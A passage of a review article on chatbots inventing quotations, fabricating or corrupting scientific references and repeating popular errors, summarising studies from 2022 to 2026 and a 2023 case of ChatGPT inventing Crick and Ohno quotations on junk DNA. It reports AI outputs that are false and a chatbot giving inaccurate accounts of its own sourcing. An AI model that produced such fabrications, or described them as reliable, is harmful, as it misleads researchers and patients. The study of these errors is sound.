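# Invented quotations, fabricated references and false scientific claims from chatbots, 2022 to 2026

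## What counts as an invented quotation, a fabricated reference or a copied error

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. Most run on a large language model, a statistical model built from a very large body of text. Chatbots came into general use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their answers are fluent and often correct, but some contain quotations from scientists who never said them, references to papers that do not exist, or popular mistakes stated as settled science. The best-documented cases are in biology and medicine.

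The common word for all of these is "hallucination", which means plausible output from a language model that is false or has no source. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, stresses that it involves no intent to deceive. Some writers reject the word because it treats software as a mind. Many who count false references write "fabrication" instead. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the US standards body, uses "confabulation" and notes the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both give human traits to a machine. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk without concern for the truth, because a language model has no such concern.

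A single word is also too broad for counting these errors. A made-up reference and a popular myth have different causes and need different checks, and a model could improve on one while getting worse on the other.

### How a language model writes

Developers train a language model to predict text. Given a passage, the model computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the fragment that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Further training (post-training) shapes how the model answers users. To produce an answer, the software picks a probable next fragment, adds it to the text and runs the prediction again until the answer is complete.

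Nothing in the prediction stage labels a statement as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling, which follows regular patterns, with facts like a pet's birthday, which follow none. Larger models stop making spelling mistakes, but no model can infer a birthday from patterns that do not contain it. The company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Kalai, one of the team, and got three different titles, all wrong.

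A scientific reference has a very regular form, with surnames and initials, a year, a title in a certain register, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The particular combination of these details is arbitrary, and for most papers it appears in few places. A model can therefore get the form right whether or not the paper exists, and readers mostly notice the form.

A closed-book answer comes from the trained model alone, which has no catalogue of publications to consult. Models reproduce many well-known references correctly, but they do so by the same process that produces false ones. With retrieval, the software fetches documents from the web or a database and gives them to the model before it answers. Retrieval helps but does not fully solve the problem. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found signs that models rely heavily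 on what they learned in training even when web search is on.

### The failures, with made-up examples

Suppose the biologist Ingrid Solberg and her colleague Peter Amadi published a paper in 2014 called "Nerve supply and limb regrowth in the axolotl", about the salamander that can regrow a lost leg. (Solberg, Amadi and the paper are invented for this example.) A student asks a chatbot about the subject.

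A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. For example, the chatbot recommends "Solberg and Tanaka (2017), Oxygen levels and tail regrowth in the axolotl", but there is no such paper. Each part of the reference may still be plausible. Solberg is a real researcher in this example, Tanaka might be a common name in the field, and the journal might be a leading one. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes several recurring patterns in fabricated references. A title appears with a plausible journal or conference that never published it, surnames from the right field are combined into a team that never worked together, and a DOI (the identifier that leads to one published work) is correctly formatted but does not lead to any work. Sometimes the title closely paraphrases a real one.

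A corrupted reference cites a real work but gets some of the details wrong, as it would if the chatbot instead gave the 2014 paper its correct title but named Tanaka as the co-author or gave the year as 2016. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, report a model that gave the exact title of a published study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the PMID of a paper on orthodontics. A PMID is a paper's identifier in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. More often, the model named the first author correctly and made up the other names. Rao and Callison-Burch distinguish an isolated error in one field from wholesale substitution, where the author, title and venue are all wrong.

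An invented quotation attributes wording to someone who never used it. For example, a chatbot reports that Solberg wrote, "Cut the nerve and the axolotl forgets how to be an axolotl," but she never wrote or said this. The quotation is invented even if it states her views fairly and the reference beside it is correct, because quotation marks mean that the words are hers.

A copied error is a false claim that a model picks up from the text it learned from. For example, a chatbot asked which part of the tongue tastes what may answer that the tip tastes sweetness and the back tastes bitterness. This claim comes from an old textbook diagram and has been repeated in a great deal of text, but all the taste-sensitive parts of the tongue respond to all the basic tastes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such an error an "imitative falsehood", which it defines as a false answer that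 has a high likelihood on the model's training text. One of its examples is the answer, from OpenAI's older model GPT-3, that coughing can help stop a heart attack. The paper contrasts this with GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). No large body of writing contains that mistake, which GPT-3 made because it had not learned multiplication well enough. A better fit to the training text should fix that sort of failure but make copied errors more likely.

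Topaz and colleagues tested whether models copy fabricated references from the false ones already in print. They took 50 passages that had been published with a fabricated reference, removed the reference, and asked models to fill the gap. When the models fabricated, they generally produced a new false reference, and the identifiers overlapped with the published fabrications in 0.1% of cases. This is decent evidence, at least in biomedicine, for treating fabricated references and copied errors as separate failures.

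### How to check each one

A fabricated reference is the easiest to catch, because a checker can search for the title and enter the DOI or PMID to see where it leads. Topaz and colleagues searched for every title in PubMed, in the wider catalogues Crossref and OpenAlex, and in Google Scholar. For suspicious items, Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, also looked through the journal volume in which each was supposed to have appeared. Indexes have gaps, so an empty search doesn't quite prove that a reference is fabricated. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, therefore advise examiners to have a person review any reference that fails the check rather than reject it automatically.

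Asking a chatbot whether its own reference was genuine was a poor check in 2023. Walters and Wilder cite several studies in which ChatGPT often answered such questions wrongly. Explicitly telling the chatbot to search the indexes seems to work better. In a small pilot by Ali and Elawady, two current chatbots were given that instruction. One flagged all ten planted fabrications, and the other flagged nine of ten, missing one whose title was close to that of a real publication.

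For a corrupted reference, the checker compares each detail with the publisher's record. Every field has a right answer, which is rare in the study of chatbot errors. The link has to lead to the paper in the title; the orthodontics PMID worked but led to a different paper.

The line between a corrupted reference and a fabricated one is a convention, and studies draw it differently. Walters and Wilder counted a work as real if they found a match or near-match on both title and authors, and treated a wrong journal name as an error. Topaz and colleagues used the title alone, with a similarity score of at least 0.90 followed by a manual check. A reference with a real title but entirely invented authors would therefore count as fabricated under the older Walters and Wilder rule and as real under the newer Topaz rule. A heavily reworded title could be classified either way under both. Small differences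 between two studies' fabrication rates may be due only to their different rules.

Quotations are harder to check because the checker needs the full text of the source, which is often behind a paywall, and has to find the exact words in it. If the words are not there, a quotation attributed to that source is false. But if the chatbot attributed the words only to a person, they might come from a lecture, an interview or a translation. No index covers everything a scientist has said, so the best remaining check is to ask the scientist.

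Searching for a copied error turns up many pages that repeat it, so identifying one takes an expert or the primary evidence. Even then, some disagreement remains. When Lin and colleagues had an outside researcher choose between their true and false answers to 100 questions, the researcher disagreed with them on 7%, though they suspected that haste accounted for part of it. Unlike "fabricated reference", the term "copied error" says where the output came from, so one should be able to point to the mistake in human writing before using it. Lin and colleagues concede that some of their questions probably drew false answers for other reasons, such as odd phrasing.

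### When the reference is real and the claim is not in it

Suppose the chatbot cites Solberg and Amadi (2014) for the claim that axolotls can regrow parts of the brain. Every detail of the reference is correct, but the paper is about legs. Even if the claim is true, a reader who looks up the paper will not find it there.

Ali and Elawady put citing a real source for a claim it does not support at the top of their three-level scale of fabrication, above non-existent works and corrupted details. They consider it the hardest to detect, because someone has to read the passage and judge whether it supports the claim. They place fabricated quotations on the same level, which makes sense for an examiner planning the work, although the examiner can check a quotation by looking for its exact wording. Topaz and colleagues did not assess support in their study, so a reference they scored as correct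 in every field could still fail to support the sentence that cited it. *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbot answers about a urological condition, has a category for links that led to a page other than the cited source but one that still contained the information. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds a further test for health advice, because a source that exists and supports the claim may still be too old, too weak or about the wrong patients for what the reader means to do.

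People also make this mistake, and did so long before chatbots. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies of medical papers, covering material published between 1984 and 2022, and estimated that 16.9% of claims misrepresented the source to some degree, with about half of those errors being major. One paper had "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Others made strong claims about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome but cited sources that never mentioned the condition. Any error rate for chatbots should be compared with this human baseline.

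In this medical literature, a "quotation" is any claim that an author attributes to a source, usually in the author's own words, and a "quotation error" is a claim that the source does not support. An invented quotation is much narrower, because it puts false words between quotation marks.

### What the percentages are percentages of

If ten chatbot answers give five references each and five of the fifty references are fabricated, the fabrication rate per reference is 10%. The rate per response, meaning the share of answers with at least one fabricated reference, is 50% if the five are in different answers and 10% if they are all in one. Walters and Wilder count per reference. Topaz and colleagues asked for one reference at a time, so the two rates are the same in their study as long as the model answers.

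Longer responses widen the gap between the error rate per claim and the error rate per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, in conversations users had flagged for errors, the new model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because each made more claims. Error rates in studies of human authors also depend on the unit counted. Medical papers use each reference for about 1.56 claims on average, according to Baethge and Jergas, and Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, got a lower error rate than earlier reviewers partly by dividing by claims instead of references.

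An abstention is a response that gives no answer, such as a refusal or "I don't know". Many tests now sort responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, as OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* does. Combining the three counts into a single score causes problems. For example, two imaginary models, X and Y, each get 100 questions that ask for a biology reference. C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers and A the number of abstentions.

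| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (C) | 60 | 22 |
| Wrong (W) | 40 | 18 |
| Abstentions (A) | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong, out of all questions: W / (C + W + A) | 40% | 18% |
| Wrong, out of answered questions: W / (C + W) | 40% | 45% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly: W / (W + A) | 100% | 23% |

Y's error rate is less than half of X's over all questions but slightly higher among the questions it answered, so a user should trust an answer from Y a little less than one from X. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) shows that the error rate over all questions equals the share of questions answered times the error rate among the answers. For Y that is 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. A model can therefore lower its overall error rate just by answering less. If X refused 60 questions at random, it would give about 24 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, and its overall error rate would drop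 from 40% to 16% even though it had become no better at telling good answers from bad. Abstention is useful when the model declines questions it would have got wrong, and only the error rate among answered questions shows whether it does.

Which of two models fabricates less can depend on whether the rate includes prompts the model declined. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated in 10.2% of all responses, the lowest share of any model, but it declined about half the prompts and fabricated in 21.3% of the answers it gave. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, had a rate of 13.0%.

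*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test of 6,000 questions, uses the measure in the last row of the table as its "hallucination rate", except that it also counts partly correct answers in the denominator. The rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. GPT-5 answered roughly half of all the questions wrongly, but its rate was 81% because the measure leaves out the 39% it got right.

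Scoring that favours abstention can reward a model that never answers. Lin and colleagues count "I don't know" as truthful, so a model that gave no other reply would get a perfect score for truthfulness. They therefore report separately how informative the answers are. Jackson and colleagues subtract wrong answers from right ones in their main index, so a model that refused every question would score zero. That score would have put it fourth of the 36 models they tested.

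## First reports and counts of fabricated references, from ChatGPT's launch to GPT-4o

### Galactica

Public complaints about fabricated scientific references began in November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Meta put a language model called Galactica online for anyone to try. Most language models learn from general web text, but 83% of Galactica's training set of 106 billion word fragments came from 48 million scientific papers (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, *Galactica*, 2022).

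Meta's researchers wanted Galactica to recommend references, so they put special markers around every citation in its training text. A user could then type a sentence, add the opening marker, and let the model fill in a title and an author. The team tested this on 644 machine-learning concepts, each paired with the paper that introduced it, on 110 concepts from other fields, and on 1,869 passages from research papers that stopped just before a citation. The largest version named the right paper for 51.9% of the machine-learning concepts, 69.1% of the other concepts and 36.6% of the passages. It beat every search system in the comparison, and accuracy rose steadily with model size.

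Taylor and colleagues took this as a sign that language models could become a better way to explore the literature than search. But a language model can produce the title of a paper nobody has written, while a search system that misses still returns a real one, and an accuracy score counts both as the same error. The team did mention hallucination as a risk, and wanted a way to verify what models generate before anyone built products on the models. They had also used Galactica to recommend missing citations for their own paper.

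Galactica's public demonstration lasted three days. According to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*, users found real researchers' names on papers that do not exist. Michael Black of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems wrote that the output was wrong or biased in every case he tried but "sounded right and authoritative". Researchers who tried it on their own fields for The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* found that it used the right vocabulary but got details wrong, such as by mixing up related algorithms.

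Meta took down the Galactica demonstration on 17 November 2022. In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, argued that people had mistaken a research project for a product. She also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. The article gives no figures for that comparison, and in Meta's own tests the largest version gave the wrong citation between 31% and 63% of the time.

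### Early reports about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and scientists soon began testing it. Teresa Kubacka, a data scientist in Zurich with a doctorate in physics, asked it about a physical phenomenon she had made up, the "cycloidal inverted electromagnon". According to WHYY's *A new AI chatbot might do your homework for you*, its answer and citations were so specific and plausible that she had to check whether the phenomenon was real.

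Kubacka's question had a false premise, but Davis (2023), in *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*, asked about a subject with a real literature, whether tweets about scientific articles increase citations to them. ChatGPT cited a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) that supposedly found tweeted articles got 9% more citations on average. Davis, a publishing consultant who had studied the link between media coverage and citations since graduate school, had never heard of the study. He searched the literature and AAAS press releases for 20 minutes, then asked a news editor at the association's journal, *Science*, who did not know of it either. When Davis asked for the source, ChatGPT replied with an apology and a statement that it could not find any such study.

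Davis thought the apology turned a careless answer into a lie. Kubacka disagreed in a comment below his post, arguing that ChatGPT cannot lie because it has no notion of truth, and that it had probably produced an AAAS study because texts of that type often mention one. Another reader had asked ChatGPT about several non-existent papers and got the opposite reply, that it never makes up papers.

In the same test, Davis asked whether childhood vaccination causes autism, and ChatGPT correctly rejected the idea. It could have copied this well-known myth, which is very common in print, but rebuttals are very common too. In its answer to the next question, ChatGPT invented a study.

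Invented quotations turned up in the same months. One of Davis's readers said that her husband, an academic, had asked a chatbot for an essay with quotations from a book on his reading list. The couple checked a plausible quotation and could not find it in the book. *ChatGPT makes stuff up*, a blog post of March 2023, reports that ChatGPT supplied several quotations, with page numbers, supposedly from a short academic book, and that none of them is in it. One was cited to page 97, although the book has only 68 pages.

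Librarians encountered fabricated references when people asked them to find the papers. In *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant*, Maggie Hicks (2023) describes a researcher who asked the medical library at the University of Southern California for 35 sources. Amy Chatfield, a librarian there, could not find any of them. Every title contained the term "loan-out corporation", and many were dated 2018 or 2019, suspiciously soon after the 2018 tax law that made the term popular. The researcher then explained that the list came from ChatGPT. Librarians at Duke University began advising readers to ask ChatGPT which databases to search instead of asking it for sources.

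Hicks also describes a small test in which the *Chronicle of Higher Education* asked ChatGPT for three articles on great white sharks. The answer named real journals and real shark researchers, but two of the three articles do not seem to exist. For one of those two, ChatGPT credited Liam Rasch and Kyle Martin, who had published a 2016 paper about a gene involved in the regrowth of sharks' teeth, with a 2019 article on the biomechanics of shark teeth. For the third reference, ChatGPT listed a real 1998 book as a 2008 journal article and named the wrong author. That reference would count as fabricated under the Walters and Wilder rule and as real under a title-only rule.

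### Counting the references

By mid-2023, anecdotes about fabricated references had reached the national news, mostly through the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Researchers had also started to measure how often chatbots fabricated references. Walters and Wilder list six earlier studies, which found that between 17% and 94% of references were fabricated. Together, the six studies covered 732 references, of which 51% were fabricated. Nearly half of the 732 came from one study of radiology questions, so the combined rate depends heavily on that study.

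Walters and Wilder tested two OpenAI models in the first week of April 2023: GPT-3.5, which was then free, and the newer GPT-4, which cost $20 a month. They told each model to act as an academic researcher and write a paper of about 2,000 words, with at least five scholarly sources, on each of 42 questions. These were questions that first-year university students write about, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge or the use of cloning to bring back extinct species. They were deliberately broad and avoided specialised science, so the test was fairly easy. The models produced 84 texts with 636 references.

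GPT-3.5 gave 222 references, of which 55% were fabricated. GPT-4 gave 414, of which 18% were fabricated. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had at least one substantive error. So about 26% of all GPT-3.5's references (0.45 × 0.57) and about 62% of GPT-4's (0.82 × 0.76) were real and had no substantive errors.

The improvement is smaller when measured per essay. GPT-4 gave nearly twice as many references in each one, so the average number of fabricated references fell by roughly 40%, from about 2.9 to 1.8, while the share of references that were fabricated fell by two-thirds.

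The fabrication rate varied widely by type of publication. For journal articles it fell from 73% with GPT-3.5 to 18% with GPT-4, and for books it fell from 23% to 8%. For book chapters it was 70% with both models, though they cited only 33 chapters between them. References to fabricated articles nearly always named a real journal, but many fabricated chapters were in books that do not exist either. The two models cited a similar mix of publications, so a shift towards books does not explain why GPT-4 did better.

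Among the real references, most of the errors were in numbers. GPT-3.5 gave the wrong volume, issue or pages for 34% of articles and chapters, but got only 6% of titles wrong. Five of the 84 literature reviews also read like reports of original research, with made-up methods and results. One of these, from GPT-4, included correlation coefficients and p-values.

In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 in the same month. They asked it for 30 short papers for a general audience, one each on prevention, recent advances and healthcare disparities in ten medical fields. Each paper had to include at least three references, with a PubMed ID (PMID) for each. Of the 115 references, 47% were fabricated, 46% were real but inaccurate, and 7% were real and accurate.

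The share of fully correct references was 7% in one study and 26% in the other, for the same model in the same month. The most likely reason for the difference is that Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked for the PMID, which was wrong in 93% of the references. They concede that the results might have been better if they had not asked for it. They tested too few references in each medical field to rank the fields. Pulmonology did worst, with nine of 12 references fabricated, and immunology did best, with one of ten.

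*The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature* reported a test on migraine prevention in which 66% of ChatGPT's 115 citations were to papers that do not exist. As controls, the researchers included some drugs with no role in treating migraine. ChatGPT produced credible-looking studies for those drugs too, sometimes with summaries and often under the names of real researchers in the field. As with Kubacka's physics term, ChatGPT answered a question with a false premise confidently and gave references. This result was more worrying because a reader might have acted on the answer.

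In July and August 2023, Mugaanyi, Cai and three colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for introductions to papers on five topics in the natural sciences and five in the humanities, and checked 102 citations. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References* (2024), they report fabrication rates of 27% for the sciences and 23% for the humanities, a gap well within chance at this sample size. In the sciences, 62% of the DOIs did not exist or led to another work, compared with 89% in the humanities, where publishers adopted DOIs later and many sources are books without one. The science topics were clinical and biomedical, and the humanities topics included psychology, so the two groups differed less than their labels suggest.

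### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

Two other studies tested both models with the same prompts. GPT-4 did better overall in each, though by a smaller margin than in the essays that Walters and Wilder collected.

In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (2024), Chelli, Descamps and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard chatbot (later renamed Gemini) the criteria from 11 systematic reviews of treatments for the rotator cuff, a group of shoulder muscles and tendons. A systematic review gathers every study that meets its criteria. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of the title, first author and year were wrong. GPT-3.5 hallucinated 39.6% of its 139 references, GPT-4 28.6% of 119, and Bard 91.4% of 104. Bard often gave several versions of one invented paper with nearly the same title.

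The difference between the three models is far too large to be chance, but Bard accounts for most of it. A standard test on the two OpenAI models alone gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Neither was much use for the job. Of the 109 papers included in the original reviews, GPT-3.5 found 12%, GPT-4 found 14% and Bard found none. Fewer than half of the real papers that the OpenAI models returned were randomised trials, which the prompt had required.

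Byun, Vasicek and Seppi (2024), in *This Reference Does Not Exist*, tested three OpenAI models on 20 recent computing papers, half about language processing and half about how people use computers. They gave each model a paper's title and abstract and asked for ten references to cite. The titles were real for 37% of GPT-3's references, 42% of GPT-3.5's and 66% of GPT-4's. When they asked for a written section on related work instead of a list, the share rose to 72% for GPT-4 and fell to 30% for GPT-3.5.

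When Byun and colleagues gave GPT-4 a passage from the paper's discussion and asked it to add citations, only 37.5% of its references were real. For the language-processing papers, the figure was 26%, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5. They suspect their prompt caused this, because it asked for a "Discussion" section and such papers often discuss their results elsewhere. GPT-4's real references were also not clearly more relevant than GPT-3.5's. When the models were asked for a plain list, 20% of GPT-4's real references appeared in the paper's bibliography, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5.

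### Familiar and obscure topics

Several researchers suspected that models do worse on narrow subjects, presumably because less of the training text covers them. Joy Buchanan and Olga Shapoval tested this in economics in 2023. For each category in the field's standard classification, they asked GPT-3.5 to summarize the whole category, summarize a well-known topic within it, and explain something more specific, such as how the car industry was changing as electric vehicles became available. They report in *New Paper with Evidence that ChatGPT Hallucinates Nonexistent Citations* that more than 30% of the model's citations did not exist, and that the share of real ones fell as the prompts became more specific. The most specific prompt also changed "summarize" to "explain" and asked for a list with author, year and journal, so the topic may not account for the whole drop. Buchanan and Shapoval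 thought the problem might well be fixed soon and wanted to log it as "a benchmark of progress."

*Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* reports that 31% of the 610 references ChatGPT gave on 12 nephrology topics were fabricated, and 20% were right in all six details checked. The fully correct share was 62% for general nephrology and below 50% for every narrower field. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites a much lower fabrication rate of 0.6% from a 2025 study by Volk and colleagues, which covered scientific topics with a broad, settled consensus.

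The most careful test of whether topic affects fabrication used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) varied the disorder and the specificity of the prompt separately. They used three mental disorders: major depression, which is very widely studied; binge eating disorder, which is less so; and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, which has the smallest literature. For each, they asked for a general review and a specialised one on digital treatments. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, against about a dozen for binge eating and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. Each prompt, run in June 2025, asked for about 2,000 words and at least 20 references. Of the 176 references GPT-4o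 gave, 35 (19.9%) were fabricated.

| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, review of digital treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (2.9%) | 3 of 33 (9.1%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (16.7%) | 11 of 24 (45.8%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32.3%) | 4 of 17 (23.5%) |

The fabrication rate clearly varied by disorder. With both reviews combined, it was 6% for depression, 28% for binge eating and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. The evidence that specialised questions raise the rate is weaker. The rate was 24% for specialised questions and 17% for general ones, a difference that could easily be chance, and for body dysmorphic disorder the specialised review did better. An earlier test of Bard in psychiatry, by McGowan and colleagues, also went against the pattern. All five references on a narrow topic had real titles with the wrong authors,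 while none of the ten on a broad topic was accurate. The familiarity of the subject therefore seems to matter more reliably than how specific the question is.

Linardon and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so each cell of the table comes from a single text. A second run might have given quite different numbers. Errors in references within the same text are also probably correlated, so the statistical tests make the result look somewhat more certain than it is. The direction of the result still fits what Buchanan and Shapoval found with an older model in another field.

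Corrupted references also remained common. Only 77 of the 176 references (44%) were real and correct. (The abstract puts the fabricated or inaccurate share at "nearly two-thirds", but the paper's counts give 56%.) Of the fabricated references with a DOI, 64% linked to a real but unrelated article, so a working link did not show that a reference was real.

### Why these rates do not form a trend

Comparing fabrication rates across models does not reliably measure progress, as the results for GPT-3.5 alone show.

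| Study | What the prompt asked for | What counted as fabricated | Rate for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugaanyi and colleagues | Introductions to papers, with DOIs | No such work found | 25% |
| Chelli and colleagues | Trials that meet a review's criteria | Any two of title, first author and year wrong | 40% |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Short medical papers, with PMIDs | No such work found | 47% |
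| Walters and Wilder | Essays on broad questions | No work with a close match on title and authors | 55% |
| Byun and colleagues | References for a given computing paper | No exact title match on the first page of Google Scholar results | 58% to 78%, depending on the task |

The rates for one model, or at least for several versions under one name, thus range from 25% to 78%. That spread is wider than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in any of the studies that tested both. Some of it comes from the definitions, since a slightly reworded title fails an exact-match rule but passes a near-match rule. The subject and the request also contribute. For example, a prompt for 20 references may produce a higher share of fabricated ones than a prompt for five because the famous papers run out.

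The apparent trend therefore depends on which study is chosen for each model. The fabrication rate appears to rise if the figures are 25% for GPT-3.5 from Mugaanyi and colleagues, 29% for GPT-4 from Chelli and colleagues, and 46% for GPT-4o from the specialised binge-eating review. It appears to fall almost to zero if they are 55% and 18% from Walters and Wilder, then 3% from the general review of depression. Linardon and colleagues saw no clear evidence that GPT-4o fabricated less than earlier models, but noted that differences in topic, task and method limit the comparison. Their overall rate of 20% is close to the 18% that Walters and Wilder found for GPT-4, but two of their three disorders were chosen for being less familiar, while Walters and Wilder used broad subjects.

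The shares of sound references are also hard to compare, because the two studies counted different errors. The share appears to fall from 62% for GPT-4 in the essays to 44% for GPT-4o in mental health, but Linardon and colleagues counted errors in DOIs, the detail GPT-4o got wrong most often, and Walters and Wilder did not.

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, because the prompts, the subject and the rule for counting stay the same. In these comparisons, GPT-4 fabricated references less often than GPT-3.5 on most tasks, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the task. The GPT-4o results in mental health have no similar comparison with either model.

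Later counts have the same limitation. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports a rate of 7.13% among 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines, and cites an earlier study that found 7.9% for GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, on a hip-fracture guideline. The smaller model's rate is well under half GPT-4o's rate in mental health, which almost certainly reflects the task rather than the model. The researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 caution that even the two orthopaedic studies used different prompts, guidelines, accounts and browsing conditions.

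## Invented quotations about junk DNA in 2023, and the same subject put to chatbots up to 2026

Laurence Moran, a biochemist who writes the blog Sandwalk, published two conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 in full, while most early reports of invented quotations only outline the exchange. In both conversations, he asked for the exact words of scientists on "junk DNA". In April 2026 he was still checking chatbots' and search engines' answers on the subject. He is also involved in a scientific dispute about junk DNA, and has written a book arguing that most of the human genome is junk.

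### Non-coding DNA and junk DNA

About 2% of the human genome codes for proteins, and the rest is non-coding DNA. Many non-coding sequences have a function, including the genes for ribosomal and transfer RNA, which cells use to assemble proteins, and the regulatory sequences that turn genes on and off. Biologists knew of both by the late 1960s. Junk DNA is DNA with no function, such as the decayed copies of old genes, and nearly all of it is non-coding.

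Writers usually credit the geneticist Susumu Ohno with the term "junk DNA", although biologists were already using it in the 1960s, as Palazzo and Gregory note in *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014). In *An Argument for the Genetic Simplicity of Man and other Mammals* (1972), Ohno reasoned from the harm mutations do. The mammalian genome has about 3 billion base pairs (the rungs of the DNA ladder), enough for 3 million genes of average length. Each gene has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful mutation per generation. An animal with 3 million genes would therefore acquire about 30 harmful mutations each generation, and its species would die out. Other geneticists had put the human figure at 0.5 at most and concluded that we have only about 40,000 genes, which would take up less than 2% of the genome. Ohno decided that at least 90% of our DNA was "junk" or "garbage".

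He did not mean all non-coding DNA. In the same paper he describes the ribosomal RNA genes, which vertebrates have in hundreds of copies because every cell needs so much of the product. He also thought new regulatory systems contributed more to the big leaps in evolution than new protein-coding genes did.

Francis Crick, who discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson, later took a similar position. Orgel and Crick (1980) argued in *Selfish DNA* that much of the DNA in higher organisms was "little better than junk", though they called the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. They doubted that all the extra DNA was needed to control genes, "although some portion of it certainly must be".

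### The conversation of March 2023

Moran (2023) had just helped to restore Wikipedia's article on junk DNA and wanted to know how far a particular misunderstanding had spread. In *ChatGPT lies about junk DNA*, he first asked the chatbot what junk DNA was. ChatGPT defined it as non-coding DNA and added that people had once thought these sequences useless, but that recent studies had found functions for some of them.

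He then asked which scientists had thought that all non-coding DNA was junk. ChatGPT named Ohno, citing a 1972 book called *Evolution by Gene Duplication*, and John Mattick, who had supposedly popularised the idea in the 1990s. The book is real, but the publisher's record dates it to 1970. The mistake about Mattick was worse, because he is known for attacking the view that ChatGPT said he had popularised. According to Moran, Mattick believes that a large part of the genome produces regulatory RNA, and has helped to spread the story that scientists once dismissed all non-coding DNA. ChatGPT probably did not copy its claim about him from anyone. Mattick's name often appears in writing about junk DNA, which may be enough to explain why it appeared in the answer.

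ChatGPT was then asked for a direct quotation in which Ohno said that all non-coding DNA was junk. It answered "Yes" and produced a passage on primitive and advanced animals, ending with the claim that "the earthworm probably has no room for 'junk' DNA in its genome". Even if Ohno had written this, a remark about an animal with no junk DNA would not show that he thought all non-coding DNA was junk.

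Finally, Moran asked whether any other scientists had held the view. ChatGPT named Crick and gave a long quotation, attributed to his 1970 article "Central Dogma of Molecular Biology", that included the words "My own belief is that these sequences are in fact junk". It also named Leslie Orgel and Walter Gilbert, who did think that most non-coding DNA had no function, but Moran had asked about a different claim.

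The quotation from Crick is the easiest to check. In the three pages of *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology*, Crick (1970) described how sequence information passes between DNA, RNA and protein, and argued that it cannot leave protein once it gets there. He did not write the quoted passage in that paper or mention junk or useless DNA. The closest he came was a passing suggestion that repetitive DNA might be copied from RNA. Moran, who had the paper, could not find the words anywhere else either. ChatGPT had given the right author, title and year, so a reader who checked only the reference would have found nothing wrong.

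The evidence that the earthworm passage was invented is good but incomplete. Moran did not own Ohno's book. The passage is not in the 1972 paper or in the first three chapters of the part of the book called *Why Gene Duplication?*, where Ohno uses "garbage DNA" for gene copies disabled by mutation. Those chapters also discuss the genes for ribosomal and transfer RNA at length, so a statement there that all non-coding DNA was junk would have contradicted the surrounding text. However, the book has 22 chapters, and the passage could be in one of the others.

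One of Moran's readers suggested that ChatGPT had copied the false quotations from human critics of junk DNA, who often misquote the literature. This is possible in principle, but nobody produced a human source for the Crick passage, and the next conversation makes the idea less likely.

### The conversation of November 2023

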